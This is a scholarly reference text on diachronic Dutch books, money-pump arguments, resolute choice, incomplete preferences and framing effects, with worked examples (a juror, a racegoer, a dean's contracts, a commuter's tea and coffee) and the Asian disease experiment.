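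Even with a persistent bookie, many philosophers reject Reflection because it seems to imply that sensible people are irrational. Briggs (2009) collects six types of counterexample in *Distorted Reflection*. In one example, from David Christensen, you are certain that you will take a drug that will make you 99% confident you can fly by flapping your arms. Reflection would require you to be 99% confident now that you can fly this way. In another, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and expect to forget it, remembering only that you have spaghetti for dinner 10% of the time. Reflection would require you to have credence 0.1 that you are eating spaghetti now.

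Briggs keeps a weaker principle that requires agents to obey Reflection only if they are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. For everyone else, she subtracts a correction D from the future credence:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r − D.

D measures how far the agent expects her future credence to exceed what her evidence will support. In an example adapted from Maher, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he is guessing. He is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. Given that he will convince you the coin landed heads, the probability that it did is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95, because half of his guesses are right. Reflection would require a credence of 1, so D is 0.05.

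### Two people and one bookie

In 1991, Christensen used a case with two people to argue that a Dutch book spread over time need not be a sign of irrationality. Suppose a wife has credence 0.6 that a horse called Juniper will win a race, and her husband has credence 0.4. A bookie sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if Juniper wins, and buys an identical ticket from her husband for 40 cents. The bookie makes 20 cents whatever happens, but neither spouse is irrational, because two people can reasonably disagree about who will win.

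Christensen compares one person at different times to two different people. If someone believes a claim today and its negation tomorrow, her beliefs are inconsistent only when we put the two days together, which is no worse than two people holding opposite beliefs. So a bookie's ability to profit from the difference between her earlier and later selves doesn't show that either self has made a mistake.

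Like the trustee's clients, the couple are sure to lose only if they pool their money. A person's earlier and later selves normally do share an account, so she bears the combined loss. But sharing an account with someone isn't a reason to share their opinions. Rabinowicz made much the same point with the married couple who traded away each other's contracts.

Briggs replies that a person's earlier and later selves should be more consistent with each other than two strangers are, because otherwise she couldn't reason or plan. She can change her mind, but she shouldn't adopt a policy for changing it that makes no sense given what she now believes. That seems a fair criticism of the racegoer, who could drop her rule of thumb this evening. It has less force against the juror, who hasn't adopted a policy of giving in to lawyers and only suspects that she might.

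The parallel between the couple and a single person is also incomplete. A bookie can ask both spouses for their credences on the same evening, but with one person he has to know in advance which way her credences will change. In the earlier cricket example, the agent's morning and lunchtime credences differed as much as two spouses' might, but no bookie could have planned to profit from the difference, because the storm clouds might never have gathered.

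### Telling good books from bad ones

Many philosophers want to keep conditionalization and reject Reflection. Since the Dutch book arguments for the two have the same structure, these philosophers need a reason to accept one argument and not the other.

Briggs distinguishes the two books because one reveals incoherence and the other only self-doubt. It is incoherent to believe a contradiction, but not to believe that you hold contradictory beliefs, since you might in fact hold them. To tell the books apart, Briggs takes the bets the agent actually makes and works out what they would pay in other possible situations, including those where she would have had different beliefs. If the bets lose money in all of them, she is incoherent.

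Suppose the lawyer's speech fails, so the juror makes only the first day's bets. Those bets would have made her $9 if the speech had worked and the defendant were guilty, so she counts as merely self-doubting. But the same reasoning seems to apply to the racegoer. If the night is dry, she makes only the evening bets, which would have gained her 50 cents if it had rained and Juniper had won.

Briggs rules out that possibility by adopting Lewis's assumption that the agent can't be mistaken about her evidence. Once the racegoer has learned that the night was dry, the test covers only situations in which it was dry, and she loses 10 cents in all of them.

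In *Diachronic Dutch Books* (2012), Mahtani objects that this assumption can also count against people like the juror. Suppose the spaghetti eater only suspects he will forget his dinner, but will know tomorrow what his credence about it is, perhaps from noticing how he responds when offered a bet. His credence is then part of his evidence, so the test excludes the situations in which he would have gained, and he counts as incoherent. But knowing his credence tomorrow can hardly make him incoherent if he wasn't before.

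According to Mahtani, Briggs accepts this verdict on the ground that a coherent agent must be certain she will conditionalize. Mahtani finds this requirement too strict. Someone watching a chess game might hear from a master that one side can force checkmate in two moves, work out quickly and correctly which side, and still not be certain that she reasoned correctly.

Mahtani later proposed a different test, modelled on logical consistency, under which an agent is incoherent only if her bets lose money however we interpret their non-logical words. The juror's book doesn't show that she is incoherent in this sense, because the bookie's return depends on her actual credence, while the tickets she has already bought pay according to the sentence "her credence is 1/2". Suppose we reinterpret that sentence so that it is false even though her credence is 1/2. The guilt ticket she bought is then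 void, but the one she sold is still valid. If "the defendant is guilty" is also false, she loses $1 on the first ticket and makes $10 on the ticket she sold, for a profit of $9.

Mahtani says that the book for conditionalization passes the test, because whatever "it rained" means, the Juniper tickets are either both in force or both not. But this assumes that the racegoer becomes certain of the sentence only when it is true under the interpretation in question. If the meaning of "it rained" can vary freely, it is hard to see what guarantees this. Without that guarantee, the racegoer could make 30 cents, as she did with the faulty weather report. Rescorla's version of the morning ticket would solve this problem. His more basic objection to the test is that people bet on what sentences mean, so a bet on the same words with another meaning is a different bet.

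Rescorla explains the difference by what the bookie can find out. To carry out the plan against the juror, the bookie has to recognise tomorrow whether her credence is exactly 1/2. If it is but he doesn't realise this and so doesn't trade, she keeps her $9 if the defendant is guilty. Rescorla thinks we have no reason to ignore such outcomes, because we can't reliably read each other's credences. People also make mistakes about their own credences, as when a defence lawyer convinces himself that he believes his client but doesn't. So the bookie could still misjudge the juror's credence even if he knew everything she knows.

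Suppose that tomorrow the juror and the bookie both become certain that her credence in guilt is 1/2. If she conditionalizes on this, her credence in guilt becomes 3/4, because that was her credence in guilt conditional on having a credence of 1/2 tomorrow. She is then wrong about her own credence, but she values the ticket at $15 and won't sell it for $10, so the bookie can't complete his Dutch book.

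Rescorla proves that if an agent obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes on whatever she becomes certain of, true or false, no bookie who becomes certain of the same thing can guarantee her a loss, even if she violates Reflection. An agent who follows any other rule is still vulnerable to Rescorla's improved version of the Lewis-Teller strategy.

The result protects a juror who worries about the speech but still conditionalizes. If the speech works, she has failed to conditionalize, and a bookie who can tell will collect his dollar. On Rescorla's account, her fault is failing to conditionalize, not suspecting that she might. He doesn't work out how people who violate Reflection would fare in cases of memory loss, so the spaghetti eater's case remains open.

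In Mahtani's variation, the agent will know his own future credence, which seems to make the loss certain again. Rescorla answers that a loss is sure in the relevant sense only if it is sure from the agent's own point of view. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, so someone who bets that they are different objects loses in every possible world. But if she doesn't know they are the same object, she hasn't accepted a sure loss in this sense, because for all she knows she might win. Similarly, even if the agent will in fact know his own credence tomorrow, he can see a way to avoid losing as long as he thinks he might not know it. Rescorla grants that this reasoning doesn't cover every weakened version of Reflection.

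Some philosophers would rather keep both Reflection and conditionalization. Van Fraassen accepts both, and Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* argues that an undogmatic reading of Dutch books spread over time can support reflection principles. Huttegger also shows that such principles follow from minimizing the expected inaccuracy of one's beliefs, an argument that doesn't require a bookie to return with later bets.

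## Agents that take their earlier choices into account

The candidate's contract and fees carry over from one of the dean's offers to the next, but she answers each offer as if she had never faced the earlier ones. She considers only the current offer and those still to come. If she also took her earlier choices into account, she could keep contract A without paying a fee.

Under Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, which rules out taking her earlier choices into account. He relies on this principle in his arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. Later in his book he defends it against resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan one has adopted even when one would have chosen differently without it.

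### One refusal stops the upfront pump

The third and last offer in the upfront pump is to trade A for C. By separability, the candidate faces the same choice as she would if the dean had made her no other offers. She prefers C to A, so she would accept. The backward induction starts from that prediction and ends with her paying $20.

Now suppose she decides at the start to keep A, and does so. She turns down C at the third and last offer, although she prefers it to A. Because she knows she will do this and prefers A to B, she has no reason to take B at the second offer or to pay at the first. She goes against her own ranking only once, and her resolve has the same effect as deleting the offer of C from the tree. A single refusal of this kind also defeats the persistent dean who repeats his offers.

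Gustafsson doesn't deny that she could do this, since he stipulates that every plan is available to her, including refusing all the offers. He claims only that she can't rationally follow that plan with the preferences she has. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) raises a different doubt, whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible. This doesn't help the money-pump argument, because if the candidate were incapable of refusing all three offers, she could not have kept A for free.

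Under separability, the candidate can remember every refusal and use it as evidence, for example about whether the dean keeps his word, but she can't treat a past refusal as a reason in itself. The opening post of an online forum discussion, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, therefore overstates the restriction when it objects that separability deprives agents of memory.

One reply rejects separability altogether, because some decision problems reward agents who violate it. The usual example comes from Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and can tell whether the traveller would pay for the ride once they reached town. The driver takes him only if he would. Paying in town would gain the traveller nothing further, so a traveller who considers only the outcomes he can still reach wouldn't pay, and the driver leaves him in the desert. A defender of separability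 can answer that being a person who pays is useful, but the payment itself is still irrational.

Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser. But he argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because the rationality of actions is a local matter, not a global one. This is a weaker claim than Gustafsson's. If resoluteness is permitted but not required, the candidate's preferences don't force her to pay, which is all her defender needs to show.

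### Six accounts of resolve

According to Gustafsson, resolute choice no longer seems plausible once its defenders explain how it works. He distinguishes six accounts of it. The table applies each account to the third offer, where the candidate has planned to keep A but could have C instead.

| Account | What happens at the third offer | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | She keeps A although she prefers C | Acting against an all-things-considered preference is irrational |
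| Revision | Her plan has changed her preference, so she now prefers A | If she has to change her preferences to escape, the original ones look irrational |
| Constraint | Her plan has made her unable to accept C | She still has the ability to accept |
| Second-Order | She prefers C, but a second-order preference for steadfastness wins | Whatever she cares about already belongs in her overall preferences |
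| Fine-Grained | She prefers "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having broken it" | Caring about a past plan for its own sake is irrational |
| Conservative | She follows the plan unless she prefers not to | She prefers C, so the plan doesn't hold her |

A defender of the Counter-Preferential Approach can say that the plan served the agent well, because without it she would have ended up with A-minus. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. By the third offer, the alternative to keeping A is C, which the agent likes better.

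Edward McClennen, whose 1990 book is the standard treatment of resolute choice, also replies that an agent can achieve "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves" (quoted in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*). This applies to the independence pump, in which the agent prefers her ticket before the die is rolled and a sure million afterwards. If her later self will stick with the coin toss, her earlier self doesn't need to pay $100 to avoid being offered the trade. Both selves are then $100 better off than if she had paid, although the later one has to turn down a million she would rather have.

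The arrangement suits the candidate less well. All her selves would be $20 better off than if she had paid, but none would object if the last one broke the agreement and took C. As Gustafsson points out, she already preferred C to A when she made the plan. She could just as well have planned to end up with B or C without paying. Whichever of these plans she adopts, she prefers another, so her preferences don't determine which one she should be resolute about.

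The Revision and Constraint Approaches share a further problem. If the candidate can change her preferences at will or constrain her later choices, the decision tree should include that option at the start, and the original pump's tree doesn't. Adding the option doesn't protect her, because the designer of the pump can attach a cost to it. If constraining her choices costs $30, for example, she would do better to pay the dean his $20.

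A defender of revision might say that the agent needs to change her preferences only during the meeting and can go back to preferring C tomorrow. Gustafsson would still count this against the original preferences, because he thinks rational preferences must not lead to trouble in any possible situation.

The Fine-Grained Approach is harder to dismiss, since many people care about keeping their resolutions and about not being made a fool of. Gustafsson replies that the candidate's reasons for the plan no longer apply at the third offer, and that a lost chance to have something for free is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that ruling such concerns irrational departs from a purely formal decision theory, which places no limits on what people may care about. A critic who holds to the formal theory can therefore resist the pump at this point, because the argument now depends on a view about what is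 worth caring about as well as on the structure of the candidate's preferences.

### Never completing a losing cycle

The candidate could follow a simple policy instead of planning her final holding: refuse any trade after which she would have paid for something she could have kept for free. Otherwise she would follow her preferences and use backward induction, correctly predicting that she will stick to the policy.

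The table, calculated for this report, compares this policy with three other ways of choosing. The agent knows the whole schedule of offers in each case.

| Situation | No policy | Never completes a losing cycle | Plans to keep A | Never trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trades at $20 each, ending at the first refusal | C less $20 | A | A | A |
| Persistent dean, fee on the third trade only | A less the fee | B | A | A |
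| Upfront pump | A less $20 | B | A | A |
| A single offer of C for $20 | C less $20 | C less $20 | A | A |

In the first row, the policy keeps her from making even the first trade. She knows she would refuse to buy back A at the end, so the first two trades would leave her holding B and $40 poorer, and she prefers A to that.

In the upfront pump, the policy blocks only the first offer. Once she has refused to pay $20 for A, none of the dean's remaining offers can pump her, so the policy doesn't rule out B or C. She takes B, because she would otherwise take C. Nobody has exploited her, but she prefers the A-minus she turned down to the B she ends up with. If having A instead of B is worth $400 to her, as in the earlier calculation, she is $380 worse off than if she had paid the $20.

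Never trading protects her in every pump, but it also makes her miss the single offer in the last row, which she would have been glad to accept. A standing plan to keep A has the same drawback. She could avoid it by making a plan only when she sees a pump coming, but that works only if she can recognise one.

*Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016), a blog post, suggests a rule for agents who don't know the schedule: stop trading in a resource once you notice that someone is exploiting you. An agent who follows such a rule could have preferences that are intransitive when asked about separately, without her behaviour over time ever revealing it. The post adds that any agent who finds hard computations burdensome will choose differently depending on the order of the questions.

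How well the rule works depends on when the candidate becomes suspicious. In the original story, the dean's first two trades look like ordinary purchases. If she becomes suspicious only when he offers A back, she stops with contract B after spending $40, even though she would have preferred to pay the third $20 and get A.

Gustafsson discusses a more general policy called self-regulation. An agent who follows it avoids, if she can, any step that might lead to an outcome she would have rejected in a direct choice among all the outcomes she could have planned to reach. This policy also rules out paying at the first offer of the upfront pump. Gustafsson's main objection is that the proof by contradiction used to defend paying at that offer still applies to this agent. He also describes a pump that self-regulation doesn't stop.

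Suppose the candidate for the dean's contracts has a lottery ticket that gives her A, B or C with equal chances. Before the draw, she can pay the dean $20 to make no further offers. If she refuses, then after the draw he will offer, for $40, to exchange A for C, B for A, or C for B, depending on which she drew. If each exchange is worth more than $40 to her, she will accept, so refusing to pay the $20 gives her the same chances of each contract, less $40. In a direct choice, she would have kept the ticket for free rather than lose either $20 or $40, so self-regulation forbids neither result, and she pays the $20.

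The simpler policy does worse here if she applies it trade by trade. It forbids the $20 payment but permits all three exchanges, because none of them gives her back a contract she had before. She therefore saves $20 but then spends $40 on the same chances.

Whether an agent with such a policy still has her original preferences depends on what a preference is. Gustafsson takes it to be a disposition to rank one option above another if one compared them. On that view, the candidate who keeps A at the third offer still prefers C and has acted against her preference. If a preference is instead whatever an agent's choices reveal, she prefers A to C in that situation and C to A when C is the only offer, so her preferences are about the situation as well as the contracts. One participant in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly says that someone who enjoys going round in cycles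 has a preference for the movement rather than for any of the states.

The policy of never completing a losing cycle changes much less. In the upfront pump, the candidate still acts on her preference for B over C and still expects that she would act on her preference for C over A, so she ends up with B. To keep A, she would have to override the cyclic preferences themselves.

### Cubitt and Sugden's theorem

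In *On money pumps*, the economists Cubitt and Sugden (2001) ask what conditions behaviour in general must meet to be safe from money pumps. They think the question had remained unresolved partly because nobody had a suitable framework for it. Their framework formally defines invulnerability to money pumps and adds a further requirement, maximal opportunism. They prove that behaviour can meet both requirements without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions.

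Invulnerability alone would be easy to achieve, since an agent who never trades is safe. A further requirement of opportunism counts against an agent who protects herself by passing up gains.

A small example, which is this reference's own, shows how inconsistent behaviour can be both safe and alert to gains. For this purpose, an agent is invulnerable if she never pays for what she could have kept for free, and opportunistic if she never ends up with one result when she could have had the same result plus money. At the start of any series of offers, she lists all the plans open to her. She crosses out every plan that leaves her with less money than another plan and is otherwise the same. If chance is involved, she crosses out a plan only when the other does better in this way however the chance events turn out. She then picks one of the remaining plans and follows it to the end. Suppose that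 she picks as follows:

| Contracts she could end up with | Her pick |
|---|---|
| A or B | A |
| B or C | B |
| A or C | C |
| A, B or C | A |

These picks form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. She also picks A when all three contracts are available, but not when the only options are A and C. Yet in the upfront pump she rules out A-minus, picks A and refuses every offer. If the dean offers only C, she takes it.

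Her choices among gambles can be just as irregular, and can include the reversal that the independence pump relies on. In that pump, she rules out the plan of paying $100, keeps her ticket, and turns down the million if the die roll makes it available.

Cubitt and Sugden also present two further conditions that would restore consistency. With maximal opportunism, these conditions imply that there is a choice function (a specification of what an agent would choose from each set of options) whose choices all fit a single complete and transitive ranking and satisfy the sure-thing principle. Under that principle, if two gambles give the same result in some event, that result makes no difference to the choice between them.

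The agent in the example has no such ranking, so if she counts as maximally opportunistic, she must violate at least one of the two extra conditions. Requiring separability would exclude her, because she keeps A at the last offer of the upfront pump but gives it up when the same offer comes alone.

Whether she avoids a loss also depends on where she thinks a series of offers begins. Suppose the dean makes one offer a day, each for $20: C for A on Monday, B for C on Tuesday, and A for B on Wednesday. If she treats each day as the start of a new series, she accepts all three and ends the week with A and $60 poorer. To avoid this, her plan must cover all the offers that are linked because her contract and bank balance carry over from one day to the next.

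The economist Peter Hammond reaches a contrasting result from a different requirement. He requires a rule of behaviour that covers every decision tree in a large class and can be explained as avoiding regrettable consequences in all predictable circumstances. He concludes that an agent's preferences allow such a rule only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and some further conditions.

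The two results are compatible because an agent can have something to regret even if nobody has exploited her. When all three contracts are available, the candidate always has something to regret, however resolute she is, and only a change in her preferences would prevent this. But Gustafsson doesn't treat having something to regret as a sign of irrationality on its own.

### Options the agent cannot rank

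An agent gives up less by following a history-based policy when it has a preferential gap instead of cyclic preferences. The candidate with a gap between the professorship and the orchestra seat can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down.

Suppose she exchanges the professorship for the orchestra seat, and the dean then offers the professorship back for $20. She has already given up the professorship when she could have kept it without paying, so she refuses and stays with the orchestra. Unlike the candidate who turns down C, she hasn't acted against any preference.

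Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal version of this idea, devised for a proposal about AI shutdown. It builds on a rule by Richard Bradley called strong maximality. The agent first eliminates every option she ranks below another. If she is indifferent between a remaining option and an eliminated one, she eliminates that too. Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan if it meets two conditions:

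- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available
- no other plan that is strongly maximal now was more choiceworthy than it at an earlier point.

The second condition breaks ties by comparing the remaining options with those available at the start. When the dean offers the professorship for $20, neither remaining option beats the other. But at the start, the free professorship beat the one with a fee and nothing beat the orchestra seat, so only the plan of keeping the orchestra seat meets the condition.

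Petersen proves that if an agent follows the rule, her preferences never force her into a sure loss, and she never accepts one that they merely permit. This holds if she makes a new plan at each choice, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. If she uses backward induction, she doesn't need that proviso. But backward induction with ordinary strong maximality, which doesn't look back at earlier choices, isn't enough to guarantee the result.

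The results require that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, so they don't apply to the candidate who ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Another paper by Petersen, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

One worry is that the rule removes the gap in practice. After taking the orchestra seat, the candidate will always refuse the professorship with a fee, as if she preferred the orchestra. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern and answers it with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off in the other direction. Likewise, the candidate was free to choose either career at the start.

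Within a single plan, she behaves like someone with complete preferences, so a critic may reply that she still completes her preferences, just at the moment when she picks the plan. But her choices across separate occasions may not fit any complete ranking. Suppose she takes the orchestra seat today when she could have had the professorship. In a fresh choice tomorrow, she may take the professorship even if the orchestra has raised its pay by $20. If she had been indifferent between the two jobs or had preferred the orchestra, the raise would have led her to choose the orchestra.

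The worry is more serious when offers arrive that she hadn't thought possible. Suppose she chose the orchestra expecting no more offers, and the dean then offers her the professorship for $20. If she extends the rule to cover this offer, she must refuse, although she never compared the two options when she made her plan. Petersen accepts that this is a form of trammelling, but proves a limit to it. If the unexpected choices bring no new outcomes, trammelling doesn't occur. If they do, its extent depends on how many groups of mutually incomparable options there are. Here there are two groups, professorships and orchestra seats, and the rule never makes her choose between the best of each.

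Gustafsson objects to any requirement of this kind, which he discusses as the Conservative Approach. He considers the last offer in the Precaution Money Pump, where the candidate has refused a free orchestra seat and can now buy it for $20. When she made her plan, her only reason to reject paying for the seat was that getting it free was better. That reason no longer applies because she can no longer get the seat free. Gustafsson grants that paying would make her earlier refusal seem irrational, but he doesn't think this affects whether it is rational to pay now.

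The candidate with a gap in her preferences has no reason, among the options still open to her, either to pay or to refuse. She can therefore let her earlier choices decide without giving up anything she prefers. The candidate with cyclic preferences, by contrast, can keep A only by turning down a contract she wants more.

Gustafsson could accept this as a harmless habit, since separability permits the agent to refuse the last offer. But his argument for completeness depends on the rule of precaution, which requires her to take the free orchestra seat anyway. If she may rely on her habit instead, she can refuse all four offers and keep the professorship without paying anything.

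## Preferences that differ by context or description

The candidate ranks the dean's contracts the same way at every offer, but many ordinary preferences vary. Someone may want coffee in one place and tea in another, or choose a treatment when a doctor describes it one way and reject it when the doctor describes it another way. A context is the situation in which someone makes a choice, and a frame is a way of describing the options without changing them. A preference that varies with either doesn't cause a loss by itself, and trades can turn it into one only if something passes from one situation to the other.

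### A flask of tea

A commuter prefers coffee to tea at the office but tea to coffee at home. Her preferences are coherent within each place. One afternoon at the office, she has a flask of tea to take home. A trader there offers to replace the tea with coffee for 50 cents, and she accepts. That evening he comes to her home and offers to replace the coffee with tea for another 50 cents, and she accepts again. She now has the tea she started with and is $1 poorer. The trader has his coffee back, and if the journey cost him 30 cents, he has made a profit of 70 cents.

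The table removes one feature of the story at a time.

| Change to the story | What she does | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| None | Buys the coffee, then buys the tea back | Her tea, less $1 |
| She drinks each cup where she chooses it | Pays for coffee at the office and for tea at home | Two drinks she preferred, less $1 |
| She judges the flask by where she will drink it | Refuses the coffee | Her tea |
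| She foresees the evening offer | Refuses the coffee | Her tea |
| The journey costs the trader more than $1 | Would accept both offers | Her tea, unless he is willing to lose money |

If she drinks each cup on the spot, she gets what she wants both times, and the trader may earn the same dollar through ordinary sales.

The cost of the journey affects only the trader, since she would lose her dollar even if he spent $5 on the trip. A partner who lives near her could save him the journey for one round. After that, the trader at the office has tea and his partner has coffee, so somebody has to carry the drinks back before they can repeat the trades.

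Foresight protects her because she can see that buying the coffee would leave her with tea less $1, while refusing it would leave her with free tea. She prefers the free tea both at the office and at home. But a different scheme can exploit her foresight. Suppose her flask contains coffee, and the trader says at the office that for 20 cents he will stay away from her home. If she refuses, he will come and offer her tea in exchange for the coffee and 50 cents, and she knows that she will accept. If her office ranking covers what she drinks at home, she would rather have coffee less 20 cents than tea less 50 cents, so she pays him to stay away. She could have kept the coffee for free by refusing both offers.

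This works only on someone who, while at the office, wants her evening drink to be coffee. Most people with the commuter's tastes would say, in either place, that they like coffee at the office and tea at home, so they wouldn't pay 20 cents to avoid tea in the evening.

A trader can tell the two kinds of people apart by offering tickets that specify the context. If the commuter prefers a ticket for "tea at home tonight" to one for "coffee at home tonight" wherever she is asked, her tastes vary by place, but her preferences about any given cup stay the same. If her answer changes when she gets home, the trader can sell her one ticket at the office and the other at home.

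fbacus, a commenter on an online forum, uses tickets in a similar way. Someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays might pay $1 to change shirts every Saturday and every Monday. He isn't a money pump, because he pays to wear what he likes that day. But suppose that for weekdays he also prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. Then he will trade a ticket for a red shirt next Monday for a yellow ticket, trade that for a green one, and pay $1 to get the red ticket back. All three tickets concern the same day, so the changing days no longer explain his choices.

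The usual money-pump argument does not cover a commuter who ranks the same cup differently at the office and at home. Gustafsson keeps the agent's preferences constant throughout each pump because he wants to find fault with one set of preferences, whereas the commuter has two sets, each coherent. Her loss resembles that of the married couple who traded away each other's contracts. Anyone who calls her irrational needs a reason why her office and home rankings should agree.

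### A preference that nobody can put to a choice

The tickets work only if a context can be written into an option and that option can then be offered anywhere. John Broome described a case in which this fails. A traveller prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be in the mountains would be cowardly.

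These look like cyclic preferences. But staying at home is cowardly only if the mountains are on offer, so his options include two ways of staying at home. From best to worst, he ranks them as follows:

1. home, when Rome is the only alternative
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, when mountaineering is the only alternative.

This ranking is transitive, and Gustafsson finds it plausible. A cycle appears only if the traveller also prefers mountaineering to staying at home with Rome as the only alternative. Nobody can offer him that choice, because once mountaineering is available, Rome is no longer the only alternative. Gustafsson calls such a preference non-practical.

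The upfront pump may fail against the traveller. An exploiter offers to let him stay at home for $20, then offers Rome, then mountaineering. At the last offer he would go mountaineering to avoid being a coward, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering, so he would take Rome at the second offer. He will therefore pay at the first offer only if he prefers staying at home with $20 less to going to Rome. He does prefer home to Rome when nothing else is on offer, but here mountaineering is on offer too. If he thinks paying to avoid it is also cowardly, he keeps his $20 and goes to Rome.

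In earlier cases, the exploiter failed because he lacked a contract or couldn't come back in time. Here he would fail even if he could supply any option at any moment, because the option he needs stops existing when he offers it alongside mountaineering.

### When two outcomes count as the same

If any difference between situations were enough to make two options distinct, no choices would ever be inconsistent. The candidate could say that a full professorship chosen over an associate one is a different option from a full professorship turned down for an assistant one, and her preferences would no longer form a cycle, as happened with the traveller's. Any theory that forbids cycles therefore needs a rule about which differences make options distinct.

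Broome's rule is to distinguish two outcomes if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson proposes a similar rule, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference. It treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

Gustafsson thinks it is reasonable to care about being a coward but not about which other options were on offer. So the traveller must be indifferent between "home, when Rome is the only alternative" and "home, without being a coward", and under the principle they are one outcome. That outcome can be offered alongside mountaineering if, for example, the traveller climbed a harder mountain last week, so that nobody, himself included, would call him a coward for staying at home.

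An exploiter can now reach the cycle if it still exists. If the traveller wanted to go mountaineering only to avoid cowardice, he will now prefer to stay at home, and he never had cyclic preferences. If he still prefers mountaineering to home, while preferring home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, he has a cycle that the upfront pump can exploit. Under the principle, therefore, only a traveller with this extra preference is exploitable, and Broome's original traveller lacks it.

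A coffee drinker who can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between either and two, may pose a difficulty for the principle. If rationality requires her to be indifferent whenever she can't taste a difference, the principle seems to count one lump and two as the same outcome, and two and three as the same outcome, so one and three would be the same as well. Gustafsson answers that she can distinguish one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes noticeably different from three and two lumps don't taste noticeably different from three.

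The principle does not beg the question against agents who care about context because of something it brings with it. The commuter may find that coffee tastes better at her desk, and a guest may refuse the last slice of cake because taking it would be rude. It is reasonable to care about taste and manners, so the principle treats the same coffee or cake in different contexts as different outcomes, and a money pump has no inconsistency to exploit.

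But suppose the traveller says he doesn't mind being a coward and cares only about what the alternatives are. For him, staying home when Rome is the only alternative is better or worse than staying home when he could go mountaineering. Gustafsson must say that this preference is irrational before he can build a pump. He can't use the pump to show this, because no pump is possible if the options are described as the traveller describes them. Someone who already agrees that the alternatives alone don't matter can accept the argument, but it gives the traveller no reason to change his mind.

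Gustafsson therefore needs to limit what it is rational to care about, as he did to rule out caring about one's own past plans. The argument against cyclic preferences then combines a premise about which differences matter with a money pump for agents who accept that premise. Similarly, fbacus points out that the pump needs agents whose preferences ignore how they came to have something. fbacus thinks this is a safe assumption about people, but still an assumption.

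### Choosing by description

A different description of the same options, unlike a different context, gives the agent no reason to treat them differently. In 1926 Frank Ramsey connected dependence on context and description with the Dutch book. Just before his remark about the "cunning better", he wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered, which he called absurd. On one reading, the Dutch book only illustrates that fault, because the bookie gets two prices for the same bets by describing them in two ways.

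In *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) model choice as a function c(A, f) that picks an option from a set A, given a frame f. A frame is information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot, the option that a website has ticked in advance, or a photograph of a casino table on a holiday brochure.

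Salant and Rubinstein warn against using their model when the extra information is relevant. A matchmaker who picks a different man for each woman isn't showing a framing effect, because each match is a different outcome. So applying their model, like applying Gustafsson's principle, requires deciding which differences matter before judging whether a person chose inconsistently or chose between different things.

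Salant and Rubinstein give special attention to people who have one complete ranking in each frame. An observer who records such a person's choices but not the frames will see her take tea from a menu on one day and coffee from the same menu on another. Salant and Rubinstein prove that, under one further condition, her choices look exactly like those of someone with a transitive but incomplete ranking, which places one option above another only when she would choose it over the other in every frame. The condition is that if she would choose an option from each of two menus in some frame, possibly a different frame for each, there is a frame in which she would choose it from the two menus combined.

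The two people differ in what an exploiter can charge them. The candidate with a preferential gap between the professorship and the orchestra does not prefer to trade either for the other. Someone with two frames strictly prefers tea in one and coffee in the other, and may pay to switch drinks each time the frame changes. But as long as the frame stays the same, she has a single coherent ranking, so no series of trades among the options can pump money from her.

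### Six hundred lives

The best-known experiment on framing comes from the same paper by Tversky and Kahneman as the two gambles that students failed to add together. They told participants that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. *Decision making in Economics* (2020) notes that other participants were randomly assigned a version with the same story but a different description of the options. In that version, 400 people would die under the sure programme, while the gamble had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would.

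| Wording | Participants | Chose the sure programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 155 | 22% | 78% |

Each participant answered only one version, so the experiment didn't observe anyone reversing a preference. But 72% chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, and 78% chose the gamble when they read about deaths. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would make both choices, because 72% and 78% must overlap by at least 50%. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same effect at about half its original strength.

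Suppose a health minister's preference would reverse with the wording of the options, and she has already chosen the gamble. A consultant offers to switch her to the sure programme for a fee and, if she accepts, to switch her back for another fee. Whether she pays both fees depends on how he words each offer.

| First offer mentions | Second offer mentions | What the minister does | What she ends up with |
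|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Deaths | Accepts both | The gamble, less two fees |
| Lives saved | Lives saved | Accepts the first only | The sure programme, less one fee |
| Deaths | Lives saved | Refuses the first, so the second never comes | The gamble |
| Deaths | Deaths | Refuses the first, so the second never comes | The gamble |

The consultant gets money for nothing only in the first row. To guarantee this, he must control the description at both steps, in the right order. Access and carry-over hold in every row, so they aren't enough on their own.

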